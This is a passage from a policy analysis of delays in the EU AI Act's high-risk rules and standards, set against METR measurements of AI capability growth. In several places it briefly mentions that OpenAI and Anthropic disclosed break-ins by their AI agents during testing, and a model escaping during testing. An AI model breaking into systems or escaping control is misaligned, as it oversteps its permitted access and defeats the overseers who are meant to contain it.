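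Capability growth over the postponement period is also hard to measure because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Sixteenfold growth from 12 hours would bring the horizon to 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks, and no task in the current set could confirm it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from November, describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure".

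### Rules written for earlier models

The dates of the AI Act's own stages give a more concrete comparison, because METR has measured models from most of those years.

| Date | Regulatory event | Leading model that METR had measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | First request for standards | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Second request for standards | o3 | 2 hours |
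| November 2025 | Proposal to postpone the high-risk rules | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours |
| February 2026 | Missed deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

The horizon grew about 200-fold between the first request and the missed deadline, though some of that growth lay in the range that Fithian found easy. In May 2023 few companies used AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. The Commission asked for standards on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, all of which are easier to define for a program that scores job applicants than for an agent.

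METR's results show why accuracy is hard to define for agents. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A standards committee has to decide which of these results counts as the system's accuracy, and the Commission wants the tests to be reproducible. JTC 21 would have found this difficult however fast it worked, but the 2023 request gave it little reason to start.

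The 2021 proposal for the AI Act is the clearest case of technology overtaking a legal text. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, but legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared and were able to add one. The timing was worse in 2026, when the Commission gained its powers over these models only after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their agents.

### Which provisions aged

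The training compute threshold is probably the provision of the EU AI Act that has aged worst. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. In late 2023 that was a reasonable way to pick out the largest models. Two months after the Act was published, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers and so uses more computing power each time someone runs it. That additional computing power does not count towards the threshold. On the WeirdML benchmark, o1-preview's horizon was 6.2 hours, about three times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June. As training budgets grow, more models exceed the threshold each year, including some that are no longer near the frontier.

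Legislators planned for this by letting the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act and classify a model below it as a systemic risk. A provider can also argue that its model is harmless despite being above the threshold. These options reduce the problem, but the Parliament and the Council have three to six months to object to a delegated act. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 in that time.

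The exemption for research and testing before release also looks dated. It rests on the assumption that a model can do harm only after someone sells or uses it, but the break-ins happened during testing. The high-risk rules rest on a similar assumption, since they depend on the purpose a provider intends for a system. That purpose is obvious for hiring software but not for a general agent that an employer asks to shortlist candidates, although the Act can treat an employer who repurposes it for hiring as the provider.

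Rules that describe a harm or a relationship have held up better. Chatbot providers must tell people that they are talking to a machine, a duty that fits a 2026 agent as well as a 2021 customer-service bot. The bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work do not depend on how good the software is. But the list of bans was incomplete, and legislators had to add sexual deepfakes in 2026.

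This supports a common objection to the comparison, that general rules can outlast particular models. A duty to make a system accurate is as valid in 2027 as in 2021. But the details that go out of date are in the standards, so general wording moves the problem from the legislature to JTC 21. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to citation. Even if a revised standard needed no drafting and went through at the same speed, models' time horizons would grow about sevenfold before it was cited, assuming a four-month doubling time.

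### Capability or diffusion

A more basic objection is that regulators should not be watching benchmarks at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace at which AI transforms society depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argued that in many fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

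The argument applies well to the high-risk rules. A bank that wants a new credit-scoring model has to test it, connect it to its records and train its staff, and a better language model shortens only some of that work. Many scoring systems are not language models. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across types of economically valuable work, so a doubling on software tasks is weak evidence of how fast credit scoring changes and weaker evidence of how many people it harms.

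There is also evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI does in ordinary work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended ones, and expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first trials. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside two AI companies. Time horizons extrapolated from METR's series at 80% success were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

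Those long horizons are extrapolations from a general index of AI capability, and METR did not measure them. Some of the work that researchers give agents may also be impossible, in which case no model could reach 80%. Still, if horizons on real work double only once a year, the postponement covers 2.5-fold growth instead of 16-fold.

Diffusion can be fast. Italy's data protection authority was dealing with ChatGPT four months after its release, and by 2025 the Irish authority was receiving complaints that people had written with AI. Chatbots spread quickly because a person can start using one without asking an employer or a regulator, whereas hiring software needs a contract and a budget.

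Systems that companies bring to market before December 2027 can stay there unchanged, so the effect of postponing the high-risk rules depends mostly on adoption, meaning how many systems companies sell during the sixteen-month delay. Time horizons are almost no use for estimating that number.

Capability is a sensible thing to track for the rules on the most advanced models, however, because a model can do damage before any customer adopts it, as the break-ins showed. Legislators did not change the dates of these rules. The 16-fold figure is therefore misapplied, because it describes growth at the frontier during a delay that mainly affects software well behind it.

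### When AI speeds up AI research

Those who worry about the gap reply that it is about to widen, because AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic in October 2026. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that the company is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

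Doubling the speed of progress halves the doubling time d, which squares the growth factor, so a 16-fold increase over the postponement would become 256-fold. A speed-up between 1.3 and 3 would give an increase of anywhere from 37-fold to about 4,000-fold, a range too wide to plan a law around. METR's estimate rests on the general capability index, so it may not carry over to time horizons, and the faster doubling times since 2024 may already include some of the acceleration.

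Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

OpenAI's account is similar but more cautious. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments. Its agents' performance is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

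Even a modest speed-up would matter for the AI Office, whose 40 advertised recruits arrive during 2027. It is a much weaker reply to Kapoor and colleagues, because faster research at Anthropic does not make a bank replace its scoring software any sooner. The reply holds for the rules on frontier developers but not for most of the high-risk rules.

### Faster rules and better rules

These calculations cannot show that a faster rule would have been better. The formula gives the same growth whether translators, standards experts or politicians caused the delay, and regardless of the rule's quality. A large factor shows only that conditions may have changed since the drafters last considered them. This matters if they would have written a different rule as a result.

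Standards finished earlier are sometimes based on less knowledge. If CEN and CENELEC had met their first deadline, in April 2025, they would have finished their standards when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about two hours. Companies would have had very useful guidance fifteen months before the original start date. But the tests would have been written before most of the experience with agents had accumulated, and any revision would have had to go back through enquiry, vote and citation.

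The Digital Omnibus moved quickly and had the same drawback. Negotiators agreed on its text in May 2026, about two months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, so the text could not take those incidents into account. A slower amendment might have settled whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, but it would have missed the 2 August deadline.

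## Ways to shorten the timelines, and what each has achieved

The Omnibus gave officials and standards writers more time but did not speed up their work. CEN and CENELEC, the Commission and several governments outside the EU have tried other methods, such as cutting steps or writing laws that need fewer of them. Some of these methods save months at a stage where saving time makes no difference.

### Fewer steps in standard-setting

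The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all standards work at the two bodies, made two decisions in autumn 2025 to speed up JTC 21. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin that the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for people following the committee, describes both. On 30 September the boards stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not asked for. The pause lasts until JTC 21 has dealt with the public comments on the standards the Commission did request.

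The October decision was more contentious. The boards asked for small drafting groups of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the drafts, would see them only for information and final comments. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the formal vote if the national bodies had approved it at the public enquiry. The boards wanted the standards by the last quarter of 2026.

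Without a formal vote, experts also lose the time to revise the text in response to the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication and address the enquiry comments there. A consumer group's objection could therefore improve the second edition, while companies were already relying on the first.

According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), several project leaders in JTC 21 wrote to ask for the consensus process back, objecting that handpicked experts would finish the drafts and that this broke the standards bodies' internal rules. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, says that CEN and CENELEC were relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the rules. The objection about consensus carries more weight because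 these standards gain legal effect, and agreement among many interests is much of the justification for letting private experts write them. JTC 21's chair later took the concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the decisions.

The package also caused diplomatic friction. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI standard setters’ pause of consensus process has international fallout*, reported that ISO and IEC refused to work in parallel with CEN and CENELEC on two standards needed for the AI Act, and that the United States and others opposed CEN leading the work. The refusal probably used up some of the time the package was meant to save.

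In November 2025, JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The table compares the plans that ETUC reported in December with the later record. The July positions come from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal.

| Draft | Plan in December 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry closes on 22 January 2026 | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
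| Risk management | Draft finished by mid-December 2025 | Enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Split into three drafts, unpublished in July |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | Missing from the July list of major drafts |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry by February 2026 | Unpublished in July |
| Cybersecurity | Comments resolved by the end of January 2026 | Unpublished in July |

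The drafting groups contributed little to EN 18286, the one success. The working group on quality management agreed unanimously on the text of the standard on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began the meeting that created the drafting groups. The standard probably did not skip the formal vote either, because iTeh Standards records a formal approval on 11 June 2026, 140 days after the enquiry closed, which left time for revision and a vote. But the approval came almost six months before its due date, so the new time limits may have helped.

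The risk management standard is a better test because experts had disagreed about it for longer. Work on it began on 9 April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project record from the German standards body DIN. In December 2025 the working group was still finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The draft for enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026, about 25 months after work began. DIN held the German public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November 2026. CEN and CENELEC would have to publish the standard within seven weeks of the enquiry closing to meet their target, so they will almost certainly miss it.

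The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. Leaving that decision to each provider probably made agreement easier, but it is the hardest question, and providers will still have to answer it once the standard is finished.

Problems with the text delayed the cybersecurity standard, so cutting a vote at the end would not have helped. The Commission reviewed the draft in autumn 2025 and identified improvements it needed before it could support a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission now plans to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. This adds an early check, but rejecting a draft then wastes less work than rejecting it after 34 countries have commented.

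Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused the delays. If so, the October package was at best a partial remedy, because it drew its drafting groups from experts who were already involved.

The Commission proposed a wider reform of standard-setting on 6 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the reform aims to cut the average time from six years to four, set clearer deadlines, and let companies use interim results to support conformity. EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation, which is already less than the four-year target. The interim results could matter more, because companies could use a nearly finished text while national bodies were still voting on it. The Parliament and the Council must first pass the reform, so it can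 hardly help with rules that start in December 2027.

### Substitutes for standards

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed its deadline, or delivered a text that does not meet the request or does not sufficiently protect fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or expected within a reasonable period. Representatives of the member states then vote on the Commission's draft.

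Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but companies have less freedom to depart from them. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must also repeal them once it cites a standard on the same requirements, so a company may have to reorganise its compliance work twice.

The Commission had a chance to step in in spring 2025, when the standards bodies missed their first deadline. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reported in April that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said it might consider "temporary alternative solutions". He mentioned guidance for providers, which could mean something weaker than common specifications. The Commission then replaced its request for standards with a new one due in August 2026, so until that date passed it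 could no longer say that the standards bodies had missed a deadline.

By September 2026 the deadline condition was met again because four foundational standards were missing. But the risk management draft was already in public enquiry, so the Commission would have struggled to argue that no standard was expected within a reasonable period. Legislators had also just postponed the rules.

Common specifications can be late too. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also covers some products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and dermal fillers, but their rules could start only after the Commission had adopted common specifications for them. Most of the regulation applied from May 2021. The Commission wrote the specifications itself, without a standards committee, but adopted them only in December 2022, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346. They applied from June 2023,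 two years after most of the regulation.

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice is the best evidence of how fast an alternative procedure can be. Drafting started on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly a thousand participants, including model developers, academics, rightsholders and campaign groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment, then the final version on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May. The duties the Code explains took effect on 2 August, 23 days after it was published and one day after the Commission confirmed that it was adequate.

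The Code's chairs finished in 283 days, while JTC 21 needed 29 months from the Commission's request to produce a draft of EN 18286 for enquiry. The chairs were faster mainly because they could take comments from participants and then decide without anyone's agreement or a vote by national bodies. The Code also addresses only a few dozen developers, most of whom already had safety policies to draw on, whereas the high-risk standards have to work for thousands of companies in unrelated industries.

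Companies could also decline to follow the Code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories do not get a presumption of conformity. The Commission could have organised a similar code for hiring software in 2025, and it would probably have been ready before August 2026. Companies would have known what the Commission wanted to see, but they would have had less protection in a dispute with a national authority.

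The Code missed its deadline, but legislators kept the date they had fixed for the GPAI duties, so companies had less time to prepare.

### Machine translation and the equality of languages

The Commission has had its own machine translation system for more than a decade, and its translators mostly correct machine output or reuse earlier translations. For *Quantifying the Effect of Machine Translation in a High-Quality Human Translation Production Process* (2020), Lieve Macken, Daniel Prou and Arda Tezcan followed 20 professional translators at the Commission, who worked from English into French or Finnish on their normal assignments, and switched machine translation off for half of the segments in each document. The translators were faster on average with machine translation, but some were not. The study predates large language models, so today's gain is probably bigger.

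French administrations report larger savings from newer AI tools. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin et al., 2026), a study by French government inspectorates, found that the legal department of the economic and financial ministries had halved the time it spent searching documents. On a public feedback service, staff using AI search cut the average response time from 19 days to three. The second figure is more relevant because it measures how long people waited. But it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the administrations supplied much of the evidence. Cunéo and colleagues add that savings appear only after a period of learning and that costs often exceed forecasts.

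The slow part of preparing an EU law in every language is the final legal check, so faster translation would save little time. AI tools may also help with the check. The German and Dutch versions of the Act were each missing a "not", and a current language model can easily find such mistakes by comparing sentences across 24 versions, which is tedious for a person. A lawyer-linguist would still have to decide which version is right and sign off the text. Nobody has published a measurement of how much time this would save.

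The delay from translation is easier to see in standard-setting. ISO registered its draft standard on AI logging on 17 September 2025, but the ballot could not open until 18 November, 62 days later, after what ETUC calls the "translation period". The experts had already agreed on the text. The European risk management draft existed in English in May 2026, and DIN published the German version on 11 September. Some of that gap may have other causes. But CEN and CENELEC issue drafts in English, French and German, and good machine translation with a quick expert check could shorten this step considerably.

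A more radical shortcut would be to let the English version of a law take effect first and add the other languages later. The EU has done something similar on a small scale. Maltese became an official language in 2004 and Irish in 2007, but there were too few translators, so the Council temporarily exempted the institutions from having to publish every act in those languages. The Irish exemption lasted until the end of 2021, although it did not cover regulations passed jointly by the Parliament and the Council. Few people in Ireland lost much, because they could read the English text.

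Doing the same for German or Polish would be much harder. Only the Council can change the language rules, and any government could block the change because the vote must be unanimous. Under the Skoma-Lux ruling, authorities could not enforce the law against people whose language version had not yet been published. An English-first AI Act would therefore have applied in Ireland and Malta some weeks before it did in Austria. The EU would gain those weeks by accepting legal inequality between its citizens, and it would still need a finished and checked English text.

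### Staff and fees

The British government hired quickly for its AI Security Institute by exempting it from many civil service rules. The AI Office cannot easily do the same because EU law sets its pay scales and nationality rules. The Parliament and the Council could write an exception into the AI Act, but they would then have to explain to other departments, which also compete for engineers and lawyers, why only one office may pay more.

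Fees are another way to pay for staff. The US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies for reviewing their applications and spend the money on more reviewers. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Congress had attached performance goals to the fees, so the money may not explain the whole drop. The office also found that a slightly larger share of the drugs approved after 1992 was later withdrawn for safety reasons.

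A drug company cannot sell its product until the FDA approves it, so it benefits from paying for more reviewers. AI developers can sell their models without the AI Office's approval, so they would gain nothing comparable from paying for more staff there. They would also be funding their own investigators, and would probably resist paying.

The Digital Services Act already funds supervision through fees. The Commission charges the largest platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok sued over the first charges, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions because the Commission had set out its method of calculation in the wrong type of legal act. The court kept the decisions' effects in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake. Such a fee gives a regulator steady money, but because platforms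 start paying only after the Commission designates them, it cannot pay for hiring before the regulator's powers begin.

The AI Act as passed in 2024 contains no such fee, and the AI Office depends on the general EU budget. If the Commission had included the Office's 40 latest posts in the 2025 budget, the recruits could have been in place when the Office's powers began. The Office would then have had more people to read replies from the 30 or so companies it questioned, but the rules would still have applied on the same day.

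Legislators can also impose deadlines on regulators, as they have for cross-border GDPR cases, where the deadlines apply from April 2027. Like extra staff, deadlines shorten the time between a breach and a decision but don't change when a rule takes effect.

### Laws that skip a stage

Other governments have brought AI rules into force much faster than the EU has with its high-risk rules. The intervals in the table run from the date each law was signed, issued or published to the date it applies.

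| Law | Final text | Applies from | Interval | Who supplies the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 months | Each developer |
| China, labelling measures | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 6 months | A mandatory standard issued at about the same time |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 12 months | A government decree and guidelines |
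| EU, stand-alone high-risk rules | 12 July 2024 | 2 December 2027 | Nearly 41 months | Harmonised standards |

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers must explain how they take existing national and international standards into account, but the law's requirements do not depend on new standards being written. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer does not follow its own framework. The drawback is that each company largely sets its own standard, so a developer can limit what the state can enforce by committing to less in its framework.

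SB 53 is closer to the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which also started on time without harmonised standards, than to its high-risk rules. Colorado's law is a better comparison for the high-risk rules. Passed in May 2024, it covers high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and lending, and it also did without harmonised standards. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026 after companies and the governor pressed for changes. So the need for technical standards cannot be the only reason governments postpone such rules.

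China's regulators issued their measures on labelling AI-generated content on 7 March 2025, a week after the mandatory national standard on how to label it, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September. Providers have to add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Regulators had published a draft of the measures for comment in September 2024, so the process took about a year from draft to effect. Companies had six months to prepare with both the rule and its technical detail available, the same period that the Commission later proposed for the EU's stand-alone high-risk rules.

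The Chinese method works best for narrow subjects. It is easy to check whether a label appears in the metadata, whereas no one has yet defined how accurate a hiring tool should be. China had also required some labelling since January 2023, so the new measures mainly made an existing duty precise. The same government directed both texts, so 34 national bodies did not have to vote. The EU followed the opposite order for its closest equivalent, the rules on marking AI output. Legislators passed the duty in 2024, and the Commission began work on a code explaining it on 5 November 2025, nine months before the duty applied.

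South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 and gave companies a year to prepare. In December 2025, a month before the law took effect, the government was still consulting on the decree that fills in the details. It kept the date, but the science ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so the suspension removed only a small penalty.

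A grace period for fines keeps a legal duty in place while the guidance is unfinished. Courts and customers can already refer to the duty, and officials can advise companies on real products. The risk is that companies ignore the duty until the fines begin, and it is too early to say how many Korean companies have done so.

### Which methods would have moved the high-risk date

The Commission's original proposal, which would have let the rules start once companies had enough support, makes it possible to estimate what each method was worth. Suppose legislators had adopted it and the Commission had confirmed the support on the day it cited the last necessary standard. The stand-alone rules would then have started

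six months after the last citation, but not before 2 August 2026 and not after 2 December 2027.

The risk management standard can serve as a proxy for the last standard, because its German enquiry closed on 11 November 2026. This choice is optimistic, since national enquiries can close before the overall deadline and another standard may be slower. EN 18286 took 265 days from the end of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard on 3 August 2027, and six months after that is 3 February 2028. The latest permitted start date, 2 December 2027, comes first, so the rules would start then, as they will under the actual law.

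The table changes one thing at a time.

| Method | Assumption | Stand-alone rules start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster legal-linguistic review of the AI Act | Half of 74 days | 2 December 2027 | None |
| Earlier hiring at the AI Office | All 40 recruits in place by August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | None |
| Instant translation of the draft standard | Saves 62 days, as for the logging draft | 2 December 2027 | None |
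| Immediate citation | Saves the 94 days the Commission took for EN 18286 | 1 November 2027 | 31 days |
| Publication straight after a positive enquiry | Saves the 140 days between enquiry and approval | 16 September 2027 | 77 days |
| Common specifications, begun in May 2025 | 283 days to write, as for the GPAI Code, and 94 to adopt | 13 November 2026 | 384 days |
| Original date kept, fines suspended | No standards needed | 2 August 2026 | 487 days |

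Faster legal-linguistic review and earlier hiring gain nothing because getting a standard cited does not depend on either. Citation does depend on translation, but the six months after citation would end 63 days after the latest permitted date, so the first 63 days saved do not bring the rules forward. Skipping the formal vote therefore saves 140 days but brings the rules forward by only 77. Once another method has saved those 63 days, all the time saved on translation counts, so instant translation and a skipped vote together would bring the rules forward by 139 days.

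The figure for common specifications is the least certain. Their subjects are harder than those in the GPAI Code, as the design problems in JTC 21's early drafts suggest. If the specifications had taken twice as long to write as the Code, the rules would have started on 20 August 2027, a gain of 104 days. The Commission would also have had to keep its first deadline instead of replacing it, and then persuade the member states to vote for the text.

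Keeping the original date saves the most time, but only by proceeding without the standards. Legislators would have had to exempt the biometric systems that nobody could yet assess. The method was feasible for hiring and credit-scoring software, and suspending the fines would have made little practical difference because many member states had no authority that could impose them. Under the original date, systems released over the following sixteen months would also not have qualified for the exemption for those already on the market.

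Legislators have since fixed the date the rules start, so faster standards can no longer bring it forward, but they can still give companies longer to prepare. If the risk management standard moves at the pace of EN 18286, companies would have it four months before the rules start. If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, companies would have it eight and a half months before, but the public's comments would be left for the next edition.
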